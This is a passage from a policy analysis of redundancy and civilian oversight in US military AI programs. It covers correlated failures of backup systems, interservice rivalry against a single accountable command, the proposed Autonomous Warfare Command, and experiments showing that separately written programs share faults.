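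Sagan's first reason was common-mode failure. In the simplest case, a single cause affects every backup, as when cold stiffened both of Challenger's O-rings. In 1989 a DC-10 airliner lost three separate hydraulic systems at once, an accident that Downer also discusses. All three lines ran through the damaged part of the aircraft, according to *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004).

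But Sagan was also concerned with units that can destroy the others when they fail. The example, as Ghaffarzadegan explains it, is the number of engines on an aircraft. Extra engines make it less likely that all of them stop, but each one can also catch fire and bring down the plane. Suppose that on each flight an engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping and a 1 in 500,000 chance of a fatal fire, and that these events are independent. (The numbers are invented.)

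| Engines | Flights lost because all engines stop, per million | Flights lost to fire, per million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |
| Two | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Three | 0.001 | 6 | 6 |
| Four | almost 0 | 8 | 8 |

A second engine makes an aircraft much safer, but each engine after that makes it slightly more dangerous because any engine can catch fire. At a nuclear facility, the equivalent danger is a guard who secretly works for the attackers, and hiring more guards makes it more likely that at least one does.

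The second reason was social shirking, which Sagan thought could happen even in elite military units. Norman suspects that it helps explain the 2004 crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. Switches installed upside down apparently caused the crash, although more than 100 people had taken part in reviews of the spacecraft. Shirking may not be the explanation, since a hundred conscientious reviewers can also miss a switch, especially if they all look at the same drawings.

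The third reason is overcompensation, which means taking more risk because one feels protected. Sagan worried that managers who thought their facilities were secure would start more dangerous projects. Norman compares this to drivers who go faster because they are wearing seat belts.

Overcompensation does the most harm when people overestimate their protection. Suppose one target-recognition system wrongly marks 2 percent of civilian vehicles, so a brigade that scans 1,000 civilian vehicles a week wrongly marks 20. The brigade adds a second system, requires both to agree, and expects almost no wrongful marks. But the two systems share most of their errors, so the rate falls only to 1.5 percent. If the commander then feels safe enough to scan 2,000 civilian vehicles a week, the brigade wrongly marks 30, which is 10 more than when it had one system and scanned more cautiously.

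A fourth problem, according to Norman, is that dedicated workers get around safety measures that slow them down. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords because they have work to do and the danger may never arise. A crew with two AI systems that often disagree may similarly find a way to switch one of them off.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The fighters were enforcing a no-fly zone that protected the Kurds. An AWACS radar aircraft, with a crew of controllers, was flying over Turkey to warn of threats and identify unknown aircraft. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review of the military investigations, describes how the fighter pilots and the AWACS crew each failed to prevent the shootdown.

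The AWACS crew knew that the Black Hawks had flown into the zone, but the F-15 pilots, who had to make sure it was clear before other aircraft arrived, did not. The pilots detected the helicopters on radar and twice told the AWACS crew that they had unknown contacts. The crew had access to electronic information about friendly aircraft in the area, but nobody told the pilots about the Black Hawks. The pilots also tried to identify the helicopters electronically but failed, and a later Air Force analysis could not establish why.

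Each pilot then made one pass to look at the helicopters, probably too fast and too far away to see their markings. The lead pilot took them for Hinds, a helicopter that Iraq flew, and asked the wingman to confirm. The wingman replied "Tally two." By the wingman's account, this meant only that two helicopters were in sight. The accident investigators thought the lead pilot could reasonably have understood the reply as a second, independent identification. The lead pilot shot down one helicopter and told the wingman to shoot down the other.

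The wingman and the AWACS crew were supposed to check the lead pilot's judgment, but each person could take reassurance from the others. The wingman had not identified the helicopters but did not object to the lead pilot's identification. The controllers heard two trained pilots handling an intercept, and the pilots heard nothing from the controllers to suggest that the helicopters were friendly. When everyone assumes that nothing is wrong because nobody else seems worried, psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance.

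The AWACS had another safeguard aboard, an officer with the authority to stop fighters from attacking. The rules required pilots to report unknown aircraft to this officer, but the F-15 pilots did not. The accident board gave this little weight because it believed the officer already knew about the intercept. If so, one more person could have intervened and did not. GAO thought it hard to say whether a direct call would have changed the outcome.

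Shirking does not fully explain the shootdown. A military judge who examined the case against the wingman found it more likely that the lead pilot had announced the attack before the wingman answered. If so, the lead pilot did not wait for a second opinion, which suggests haste more than misplaced trust. Officials told GAO that rivalry between F-15 and F-16 pilots had intensified at the time, and one thought it may have led to the apparent rush to shoot. The helicopters were also on a different radio frequency and could not hear the fighters. One official counted more than 130 separate mistakes.

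Afterward, commanders added the helicopters' flight times to the daily schedule for all aircraft, gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters, and had white stripes painted on the helicopters' rotor blades. These changes mostly gave the existing checkers better information. Two services that share a battlefield need some connection between them to operate safely, even though normal accident theory treats connections as a source of risk.

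### When agencies leave the work to each other

Sagan's guards presumably all want to keep the attackers out, but government agencies may disagree with their political superiors about what the goal should be. Earlier work on redundancy took each agency's behavior as given, but Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, built a game-theoretic model in which agencies respond to their superior and to each other.

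A political superior, whom Ting calls the principal, chooses how many agencies will handle a task. Each agency has its own policy preferences, which may be opposed to the principal's. The agencies choose which policies to pursue or how much effort to put in. Since effort is a burden, an agency that would benefit from another's work has a reason to let the other do it.

The volunteer's dilemma, a standard example that is simpler than Ting's model, shows how this can make two agencies worse than one. Suppose the Army and the Air Force have bought the same AI model and want to know whether it mislabels ambulances. A test costs $1 million and is worth $4 million to each service, no matter which one runs it. If the Army were the only user, it would certainly run the test, because it would gain $3 million.

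With two services, each would prefer that the other pay for the test. They might agree that one of them always will, in which case the other adds nothing. If they cannot agree, the game has a stable outcome in which each runs the test 75 percent of the time. Each service then gains $3 million on average whether it tests (4 − 1) or waits for the other (0.75 × 4), so neither has a reason to change. But there is about a 6 percent chance (0.25 × 0.25) that both wait and nobody tests the model. With three services, each tests only half the time, and the chance that nobody does rises to 12.5 percent.

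Ting found that this kind of problem can make several agencies less effective than one when at least one of them wants roughly what the principal wants. That agency would probably have done the work alone, but it may hold back when others are added. Redundancy is more useful when the agencies' preferences differ from the principal's, because the principal cannot count on any single agency and a second one can bring the result closer to what the principal wants.

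A secretary of defense who wants thorough tests for harm to civilians would need to know whether the services already value such tests. If the Army does, giving the Air Force the same job could weaken the Army's effort. If both services regard the tests as a nuisance, a second program is more likely to help.

Ting also found that redundancy can be unnecessary if the principal can take the task away from an agency. The threat of losing the task may be enough to make a single agency behave. This would favor a single military AI program under a secretary willing to end it, but the threat has to be believable. The program's supporters in Congress may resist, and the secretary may not be able to tell when the program should be ended.

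### Replies to Sagan

In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) accepted that guards affect one another's performance and added to Sagan's list of problems. A facility that needs more guards quickly may cut training, rush background checks or make its existing guards work overtime, and interviews with guards suggested that some US nuclear plants had done so after 2001. But Bunn pointed out that Sagan had shown only that these effects were possible, and that there was no public data on how strong they were.

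The strength of the shirking effect matters a great deal. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with models in which each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by a constant fraction. If each of *n* guards has a chance *e* of stopping an attack, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This gives the following results.

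| Guards | Each extra guard subtracts 15 points | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.85 | Each extra guard multiplies by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

In Sagan's version, two guards are best and six are useless. Bunn found this implausible because many facilities have large guard forces, and their managers evidently think the guards still work. With a 15 percent reduction instead of a 15-point one, the best number is about five, and adding more does little harm at first. With a 5 percent reduction, adding guards keeps helping until hardly any risk remains.

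Larger groups can also make each member more effective. Some guards at American plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to lose, and a stronger force might stand and fight. A larger force can follow a two-person rule, under which nobody is alone with something that could cause a catastrophe. A traitor also matters less in a large group. If one of five guards is helping three attackers, the defenders are in serious trouble, but one traitor among twenty guards should make little difference.

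This last argument, that a traitor can be outnumbered, applies poorly to software. If the Army runs twenty copies of the same target-recognition program, a hidden fault affects all twenty, so adding copies does not make the faulty ones a minority. The argument might hold for twenty programs that different people built from different data, but no military is likely to pay for that.

Bunn suggested measuring the effects. American nuclear facilities already held mock break-ins using equipment like that for laser tag. An independent tester could vary the number of guards and record how well they did. The results would need some correction, because guards who know they are being watched probably shirk less. A military could similarly test the people who review its AI outputs by planting known errors and varying how many reviewers are assigned to check each output.

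According to Ghaffarzadegan's summary, Carroll (2004) argued in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* that the most important effect of redundancy is that it makes people feel safe. Carroll also urged analysts to consider the logic of operating a system as well as the logic of designing it. A designer may add a second AI system expecting operators to treat a disagreement as an alarm, but operators may worry less because there is a second system. Unless both understand what the second system is for, it may only make people feel safer.

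Ghaffarzadegan's simulation made these arguments more precise. In the version that sets out the equations, a country has eight guards for two risky facilities that together need ten. Managers hire more whenever they think security is too low, but they take months to notice a change and months to hire. If hiring has no side effects, security reaches the desired level.

Ghaffarzadegan then added Sagan's mechanisms, separately and in combination:

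- For common-mode failure, the managers can properly supervise only ten guards. As the force grows beyond that, terrorists find it easier to infiltrate, and infiltrators make the attackers stronger. Security improves at first, then falls, and the managers respond by hiring even more guards, which makes it worse.
- For shirking, each guard's effectiveness falls to 70 percent when there are 1.2 times as many guards as needed, and to 55 percent when there are twice as many or more. Security still reaches the desired level, but at a much higher cost. On these figures it can take about 17 guards to do the work of ten.
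- For overcompensation, managers open more risky facilities when they feel secure and cut back when they do not. This alone does not cause a backfire, but it keeps the country close to the point where infiltration can.

The simulation supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, common-mode failure and shirking, but only common-mode failure made security worse on its own. Shirking wasted effort and increased the damage from common-mode failure, because less effective guards led to more hiring and so to more infiltrators.

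These results depend on the simulation's assumptions. Shirking could not cause a collapse because Ghaffarzadegan assumed that effectiveness never falls below 55 percent, whereas in Sagan's illustration it falls to zero. Common-mode failure made adding guards backfire because the managers' ability to supervise stayed fixed while the force grew. When Ghaffarzadegan let supervision grow with the number of guards, security recovered even with all three mechanisms present. The simulation is better evidence about the logic of the argument than about real guards, but its main lesson seems relevant to the Department, which is adding AI programs quickly and was still working out in August 2026 who is responsible for what. A second program is more likely to be worth having if the people who supervise both programs have enough staff.

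Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, also thought that Sagan had exaggerated the pitfalls of redundancy. This seems right for the aircraft and guard examples, where one or two extra units usually help and problems start only when more are added. It is less clear for weapons, because each additional armed system can attack the wrong target on its own.

### Autonomous weapons

Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, applied normal accident theory to weapons that would choose and attack targets without a person's approval. Scharre's main concern was damage potential, the harm a system could do after it starts to fail and before a person can correct it. A weapon that waits for approval before each shot may make one mistake before someone notices, while an autonomous one might keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition. If many weapons have the same flaw, they might all fail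 this way at once.

An incident during the 2003 invasion of Iraq suggests how this might happen. On March 24, a US Army Patriot air defense battery shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. The Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an enemy missile. The electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft should have caught the error but did not, and the Army had seen it perform poorly in many training exercises. The human operator, who had to approve the shot, accepted the software's classification.

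Scharre counts this as the failure of three independent systems, but the operator does not seem very independent. Army investigators criticized Patriot crews for "trusting the system without question." A person who approves whatever the software reports will fail whenever the software does, so the battery had fewer real checks than it appeared to have.

The second accident is closer to what Perrow had in mind. After the first, the Army kept its Patriots in standby mode so that they could not fire automatically. On April 2, a battery falsely detected an incoming missile, probably because of electromagnetic interference, which may have come from an unusual arrangement of radars in the field. The operator brought the battery to ready status to prepare for an attack, but either did not know or had forgotten that it was set to fire automatically once ready. The battery fired, and its missile hit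 a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. Standby mode was a new safeguard, but combined with the automatic setting, it meant that a command to prepare the battery also made it fire.

Such accidents can be very unlikely on any one occasion but likely over a whole war. The coalition had 60 Patriot batteries in the invasion, and its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so there were possibly millions of occasions when a battery could have mistaken a friendly aircraft for an enemy. If the chance of a mistake were one in a million each time, three million independent occasions would give a 95 percent chance of at least one mistake.

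*Machine Failing* (2024) disputes that military software accidents are normal in Perrow's sense. In an earlier Patriot failure, the system lost track of an incoming missile after running for too long. Specialists understood the cause and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer for so long without restarting it. *Machine Failing* attributes the underlying problem to poor contact between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) considers the findings of the rival high-reliability school of limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

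If *Machine Failing* is right, parallel programs may be harmful because they divide experienced staff, rather than because of complexity. Each program needs its own contact between users and developers, and the Department has only so many experienced people to provide it. However, a single program with poor contact would spread its uncorrected faults to every unit that used it.

Scharre's warning about many weapons failing at once also gives some support to parallel programs, because such failures are most worrying when every weapon runs the same software. Scharre's remedy was to keep a person involved where possible, since people can adapt to situations designers did not expect. That only works if the person has the time and information to disagree with the machine.

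### What can go wrong between unconnected programs

Yellman divided related failures into two types. In a cascading failure, one unit's failure causes another's. In a common-external-cause failure, something outside the units makes them fail together. The distinction helps show which of the dangers above would affect unlinked programs, such as an Army system and an Air Force system that each monitor only their own service's drones.

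Cascading failures and Perrow's unforeseen interactions require some connection between systems. Two systems that send results to the same targeting software are connected, and a bad output from either could cause errors in the other. Equipment can also be connected just by operating in the same area, as it was in the second Patriot accident if interference between radars produced the false missile track. Separate drone programs that fly over the same road might interfere with each other in a similar way, even if their managers have never met.

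By contrast, a shared cause, such as a commercial model that two services both license, can affect programs that are otherwise completely separate. The risk of wrongful action also adds up across programs with no link between them, much as each added engine adds a chance of fire, because every armed system that passes overhead may endanger a civilian on the road.

Shirking and overcompensation require only a belief about what other people are doing. An Army tester might skip a test for ambulances after hearing that the Air Force is testing the same model, even if the Air Force has no such test. A commander might accept more risk because he or she believes another service has a system that would catch mistakes. Ting's free-riding also requires that an agency benefit from the other's work. A service with its own sensors and targets benefits little from a test on another service's sensors and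 targets.

The services' refusal to rely on one another's certifications wastes months when the systems and conditions are similar, but it also means that the Army cannot use the Air Force's tests as a reason to skip its own. If the Department made certifications transferable, it would need to check that at least one service was still testing properly.

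## Rivalry or a single command: two views of civilian control

A secretary of defense who wants to know whether the Army's target-recognition software mistakes civilian trucks for tanks usually has to ask the Army, which ran the tests and wants to keep the program. One way to reduce this dependence is to keep the services in competition, so that the others have a reason to look for the Army's mistakes. Another is to put a single official in charge, so that the secretary knows whom to ask and whom to dismiss if the answer is false. Both sides want civilians to have more control, but they disagree mainly about whether the services, left to themselves, will expose each other's faults or make deals to hide them.

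### Why rivalry might help

Congress brought the armed services together under one secretary after the Second World War, partly in the hope that they would quarrel less. The political scientist Samuel Huntington (1961), in *Interservice Competition and the Political Roles of the Armed Services*, argued that the quarrels continued and that civilians gained from them. Officers who might have fought the government fought each other instead, and civilians settled their disputes. An admiral who thought the Navy had too little money, for example, could blame the Air Force rather than the president. A president who turned down one service's plan could also often find support from another service.

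By the 1990s Harvey Sapolsky, who studied defense politics at MIT, thought the services were getting along too well. In *Interservice Competition: The Solution, Not the Problem* (1997), he compared their cooperation to a cartel, in which firms agree not to undercut one another. Officers who defend each other's budgets do not tell civilians which budget is too big. Sapolsky wanted civilian leaders to encourage competition, because services that fear losing money and missions will offer new ideas and criticize their rivals'.

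The economist William Niskanen, a former analyst in McNamara's Pentagon, gave a more general version in *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971). In his model, a government bureau is the only supplier of a service and knows what it costs, but the politicians who pay for it do not. The bureau wants a large budget, so it makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer that the politicians will only just accept.

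Suppose a military service can field armed drones for $30 million a squadron, and *Q* squadrons are worth 50*Q* − *Q*² million dollars to the politicians, so each extra squadron is worth less than the one before. The politicians do best with ten squadrons, which cost $300 million and are worth $400 million, a net gain of $100 million. But a service with no competitor can propose 20 squadrons for $600 million. Those are worth exactly $600 million, so the politicians have no reason to refuse, but they gain nothing. If a second service offers ten squadrons for $300 million, the politicians learn the real price and have a better option.

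Gary Miller and Terry Moe (1983), in *Bureaucracy, Legislators, and the Size of Government*, objected that Niskanen treated politicians as too passive. If politicians ask for a price per squadron before revealing how many squadrons they want, even a lone bureau loses much of its advantage. Competition is therefore one remedy for a monopoly, and asking for prices this way may be another.

The argument from information, which Sapolsky and Niskanen share, needs roughly these premises:

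1. Civilians know less than the services about what a system costs and how it fails.
2. Each service can discover its rivals' weaknesses.
3. Each service gains by telling civilians about them.
4. Civilians can tell a sound report from a self-serving one.
5. Civilians can act on what they learn, for example by moving money or a mission to another service.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is harder to satisfy for AI than for ships and aircraft. An Air Force engineer can learn a lot about a Navy missile by watching it fly, but to judge the Army's target-recognition software, the engineer needs the model, the drone video and the correct labels, all of which the Army holds.

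Whether the third premise holds depends on how far ahead the services look. Suppose the Army and the Air Force each gain 3 units of money or influence a year if both keep quiet about flaws in the other's software. If the Army exposes a flaw in the Air Force's software, it gains 5 that year, but the Air Force retaliates and each gains only 1 a year afterward. Exposure therefore gains the Army more than silence over one year (5 against 3) but less over three years (7 against 9). The two services expect to deal with each other for decades, so they may well usually stay silent unless a secretary rewards the one that speaks up.

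A result from economic theory is encouraging for the fourth premise. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) showed that a poorly informed decision maker can reach the right decision from biased advisers if the advisers' interests conflict enough and they can omit facts but not invent them. Results from a shared test come close to meeting the condition against invention, but a service's forecast of how its drones would perform in a war five years from now does not, because nobody can check it in time.

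### Patrols and alarms

Peter Feaver's *Armed Servants* (2003) helps explain when a rival's criticism would change what a service does. Feaver applied principal-agent theory, with civilians as the principal and the military as an agent whose work they cannot fully observe. A service "works" when it does what civilians asked in the way they would want, and it "shirks" when it does anything else. This is much broader than the social shirking of guards who leave the job to each other. Even hard-working officers can shirk, by stalling on an order or inflating the estimated cost of an option they dislike. Feaver also held that civilians have a right to be wrong, so a service that quietly corrects a bad policy has weakened civilian control even if the result is better.

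In a simple version of the theory, a service shirks when its gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance that civilians find out. Suppose the Army would gain 2 by hiding that its software performs badly at dusk, and would lose 10 if civilians found out. It hides the flaw if the chance of discovery is below 20 percent. If only the secretary's auditors are looking, and they have a 12 percent chance of finding the flaw, the Army hides it. If the Air Force also has an independent 10 percent chance of finding and reporting it, the chance of discovery rises to 20.8 percent (1 − 0.88 × 0.90), and the Army does better to admit the problem. Even a rival that notices only one flaw in ten can therefore change the Army's behavior. But if the Air Force cannot see the Army's test results, its chance of noticing the flaw is close to zero, and the Army still hides it.

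Political scientists distinguish "police patrol" oversight, in which auditors and inspectors check regularly, from "fire alarm" oversight, in which outsiders complain when something goes wrong. Patrols take staff and time, which are limited for a secretary with hundreds of AI projects. Alarms require less of both because outsiders do the monitoring. Journalists and think tanks can raise alarms, but officers in a rival service usually know more about weapons and may have the clearances to discuss secret ones.

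Such alarms are unreliable because rivals raise them for their own purposes. If the Army and the Air Force both consider a rule on human approval of strikes a nuisance, neither has much reason to report the other for ignoring it. And if the Air Force complains about every Army program, civilian officials will probably stop listening, even when the complaint is right. Rivalry seems most likely to reveal faults that could shift funding from one service to another, such as poor accuracy or a high price. It is less likely to reveal harm to civilians that doesn't affect any service's budget.

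### Why one accountable official might help

The main American statement of the opposite view is the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986, which reorganized the leadership of the Defense Department. Until then the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the services, advised the president as a committee. Each chief had a service to protect, and the chiefs usually looked for a position they could all sign. Civilians therefore got little benefit from the rivalry between the services, because the chiefs settled their differences before civilians heard about them.

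Reformers also pointed to the failed attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980. Marine pilots flew Navy helicopters into the desert to meet Air Force transport planes carrying Army commandos. The force had never held a full rehearsal. Eight Americans died when a helicopter hit one of the planes. Reformers saw the difficulty of saying which service had failed as part of the problem.

The act made the chairman of the Joint Chiefs the principal military adviser to the president and the secretary, and allowed the chairman to give advice without the other chiefs' agreement. It gave the combatant commanders, who direct operations, more authority over the forces assigned to them from all services, and made the commanders answer to the secretary. The first purpose listed in the law was to strengthen civilian authority in the Department.

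Supporters of a single authority can grant that civilians lack information, but they argue that civilians also lack attention, and that knowing about a problem is little use unless somebody has to fix it. If a secretary orders that target-recognition software stop marking vehicles near hospitals, four services must each turn the order into technical instructions. If each gets it right 95 percent of the time, independently, all four do so only about 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴). When something goes wrong, each service can blame another's data, network or operators. With one official and one set of instructions, the order is carried out correctly 95 percent of the time, and that official is clearly responsible when it isn't. However, in the other 5 percent of cases it goes wrong everywhere.

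A single commander does not guarantee coordination. In 1994, eight years after the Goldwater-Nichols Act became law, two U.S. fighters shot down two U.S. Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq, even though all four aircraft were under the same task force. But the shootdown does not show that separate commands would have coordinated better.

The more serious reply is that unified advice can leave civilians without a real choice. The historian Richard Kohn (1994), in *Out of Control*, was among those who worried that the chairman, then Colin Powell, had become too powerful for civilians to resist comfortably. In Niskanen's terms, the chairman can become a monopoly supplier of military advice. A chairman who wants a certain plan can present it between one that is obviously too weak and another that is obviously too dangerous, leaving the president only one realistic option.

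Goldwater-Nichols partly addresses this by letting a chief who disagrees with the chairman submit a separate opinion, which the chairman must pass on. But the right to dissent is useful only if officers are willing to use it, and a chief who often contradicts the chairman may suffer for it later.

The act also left much of the rivalry in place. The services still recruit, train and equip forces, and the combatant commanders mostly use what the services provide. A combatant commander who thinks a service has supplied bad drones has good reason to complain and no purchasing decision of their own to defend. The newest American plan for military drones would weaken this separation between those who buy equipment and those who use it.

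### Autonomous Warfare Command

On September 30, 2026, Secretary Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of autonomous and robotic systems in all the services. Vincent (2026) reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* that it would have "service-like authorities." This probably means it could train and equip forces and buy some of its own weapons, as a service does, as well as plan how to use them. US Special Operations Command already works similarly.

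The idea had grown quickly. In April, Hegseth had told Congress to expect only a "sub-unified" command, one inside an existing combatant command. At about the same time, the Department asked for some $54 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had previously received about $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts' *Autonomy*. All the drone and counter-drone requests totaled nearly $74 billion.

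Hegseth's stated reasons were about speed. In Vincent's account of the speech, the lesson of Ukraine was the need for "a purpose-built system that maximizes the ability to adapt." Hegseth wanted to link weapons purchasing to combat, so that soldiers, engineers and entrepreneurs could improve weapons together, and to move decisions and money closer to frontline units. *Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech* (2026) reports that the Department called the plan the fastest peacetime operational shift in modern military history.

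A team called Project Agincourt, after the English victory of 1415, has a year to prepare the command. Its leaders are Owen West, on leave as director of the Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief. They report directly to Hegseth. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, described the plan they issued on November 30:

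- By December 4, they were to send guidance to the joint force and tell the services to set up career fields for robotics.
- By December 31, they are to confer with Congress about the command's acquisition and service-like authorities.
- By January 7, 2027, the Department is to send the president its choice of commander.
- By October 1, 2027, the command is to reach initial operational capability, meaning that it can begin to do its job.

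The memo also gave the command's approved mission, which is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable unmanned systems, adapt them quickly and win "the cost exchange." Winning that exchange means the enemy spends more to defeat a weapon than the United States spent to build it. Neither this mission nor the reasons Hegseth gave in the speech include safety or civilian oversight. The command could still be safe, but nobody designing it has the stated task of making it easier to oversee.

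Oversight did come up in the Senate, where the Armed Services Committee had proposed a similar command in June. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems* reports that an official said the command would give the Department both guardrails and authorities. Its examples are authority to test systems and to buy limited numbers of them, which sound more like powers than guardrails. Committee members had also argued at length about two alternatives, creating a separate military service or leaving drones with the existing services and commands.

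The committee's text, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would allow but not require the president to establish the command. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Air Force would each set up a component command under it. In October, Myers and Tucker reported in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that Hegseth also planned a component command in each service. The bill would exclude space systems, autonomous cyber capabilities and nuclear command and control. It would cover swarms and the AI that steers drones, so it would probably also cover the target-recognition software aboard the brigade's drone.

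### Who would watch the commander

Someone who favors unified authority could find much to support in the Senate version. A member of Congress who asks what the military spends on autonomous drones now has to add up figures from several services. The bill would give the command its own category in the defense budget and require a report to Congress within 180 days, then every year for five years. A secretary who wanted to change how drones identify vehicles could give the order to one general.

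Responsibility would still be less clear than that suggests. The commander could not direct operations in another combatant command's region unless the commander there transferred control or the secretary ordered it. If a drone in the Middle East struck a school bus, one four-star officer might be responsible for how the drone worked and another for how the force used it. Each could blame the other, much as the services did before 1986.

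The Air & Space Forces Association (AFA), a nonprofit that promotes the Air Force and Space Force, objected to the command for a related reason. In a letter to the committee's leaders, AFA (2026) argued that separating unmanned aircraft from the crewed aircraft they fly beside makes little sense, and that the new command would slow the work it was meant to speed up. Brandon Carr of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favors military restraint, told Responsible Statecraft that many robotic systems will become part of a soldier's personal equipment and do not suit centralized control.

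The association's letter is an example of a warning from an interested party. The Air Force stands to lose some control over drones, so its supporters have a motive to find fault with the plan, and senators should allow for that. But the same motive led them to study the bill closely and make an argument that senators can check. If there had been a single drone organization and no dissatisfied service, the association might not have written the letter.

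Supporters of rivalry should worry most about testing. The Senate bill would have the same officer help to set requirements, buy early versions of drones and serve as the principal authority for operational tests, which are meant to show whether a weapon works in realistic conditions. The Department's independent test director would still oversee programs on the test office's own list, but the Department had asked to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, as Liang (2026) noted in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. In Feaver's terms, the bill and the cut would weaken both the patrol and the alarm. An Air Force tester in a component command might still notice that the drones' software fails at dusk, but would report it to the commander who had bought the software and approved the tests.

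Some competition would survive under a single command. The Defense Innovation Unit expected to run selection competitions among companies for the smaller command that Hegseth first planned, according to DIU's *Autonomous Warfare*. Such competitions can reveal prices, which was Niskanen's main concern. They are less likely than a rival service to expose problems with systems already in service, because a company that criticizes its only military customer risks its next contract, while a rival service does not need the command's business.

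A single command also would not necessarily reduce the number of people civilians have to supervise. It would add a new headquarters at the top and a component command, with its own headquarters, in each of four services. CSIS's *Form Follows Function* counts one or two civilians in the chain of command for the military services, against more than 40 four-star officers. Hegseth's announcement came with a plan to cut the number of generals and admirals by 20 percent, which could help but would not fix the shortage of civilians.

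One can accept much of the case for a single commander without accepting the testing arrangement. Congress could leave the commander in charge of training, common standards and buying, but give operational testing to an office outside the command with enough money to do it. It could also require the command to share its test data with the services. This would slow the work somewhat, and Hegseth's whole purpose is speed. But it would preserve an outside source of information, which Sapolsky and Niskanen wanted from rivalry, and keep the single line of responsibility that Goldwater-Nichols was meant to provide.

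It is uncertain how much influence Congress will have. According to Vincent, a new unified command needs authorization in law, but the Senate bill would have the president act under an existing section of the law on combatant commands. Congress may therefore have more leverage over the command's service-like authorities and its funding. Myers (2026) reports in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* that the start-up funds were to come from a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that can pass the Senate by a simple majority, and that its passage was in doubt in October.

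Under the November memo, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass legislation. Hegseth might then get one accountable commander without the Senate bill's conditions, which include the annual reports, the separate budget category and a $20 million limit on each contract for experimental or early equipment. That would increase the secretary's control over drones, at least on paper, but give Congress less information about them than the bill would.

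## Whether separately built AI systems fail independently

A second target-recognition program helps the brigade as a backup only if it recognizes tanks the first one misses, and as a cross-check only if it disagrees when the first one is wrong. The calculations so far mostly assumed that the two programs fail independently. Experiments with software and AI models show how far that assumption holds.

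ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method* describes a model that reliability engineers can use to relax the assumption that units fail independently. In this model, a fraction β of each unit's failures have a shared cause that makes all units fail at once, and the rest occur independently.

Suppose each program misses 10 percent of tanks, and a fifth of those misses have a shared cause, such as a camouflage pattern that neither program has seen. Both programs then miss the same 2 percent of tanks because of the shared cause. Each misses another 8 percent for its own reasons, and these separate misses overlap on about 0.64 percent of tanks (0.08 × 0.08). Together, both programs miss about 2.6 percent of tanks (0.02 + 0.0064), compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent. Adding a second program still removes almost three quarters of the misses, but adding a third would lower the figure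 only to about 2.05 percent, because all three would still miss the 2 percent with the shared cause.

Shared causes weaken a cross-check more, because a cross-check usually guards against rarer errors. With independent errors, requiring both systems to agree cut the share of civilian vehicles wrongly marked from 2 percent to one in 2,500. If a fifth of each system's errors have a shared cause, it cuts that share only to about one in 235 (0.004 + 0.016² ≈ 0.0043). The one-fifth figure is invented, and the real one has to come from testing.

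### Twenty-seven programs for one missile interceptor

Engineers proposed N-version programming in 1978, and within a few years some were relying on pairs of separately written programs. In the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red. Both systems could stop safely when their programs disagreed, much as a weapon can hold its fire.

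Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They asked students at two American universities to write the same program for a simple anti-missile system without discussing it with each other. The program read simulated radar points, checked 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fitted inside a circle of a given size, and decided whether to launch an interceptor. Each of the 27 versions had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all the versions on the same million cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

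Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time, including six that never failed. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. On two cases, eight programs failed together.

Programmers with different backgrounds still made the same mistakes. Each of the common faults that Knight and Leveson found in their first analysis affected versions from both universities, and the most experienced real-time programmer made several of the same mistakes as the others. Four students assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and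 forgot that the angle could also be 180 degrees.

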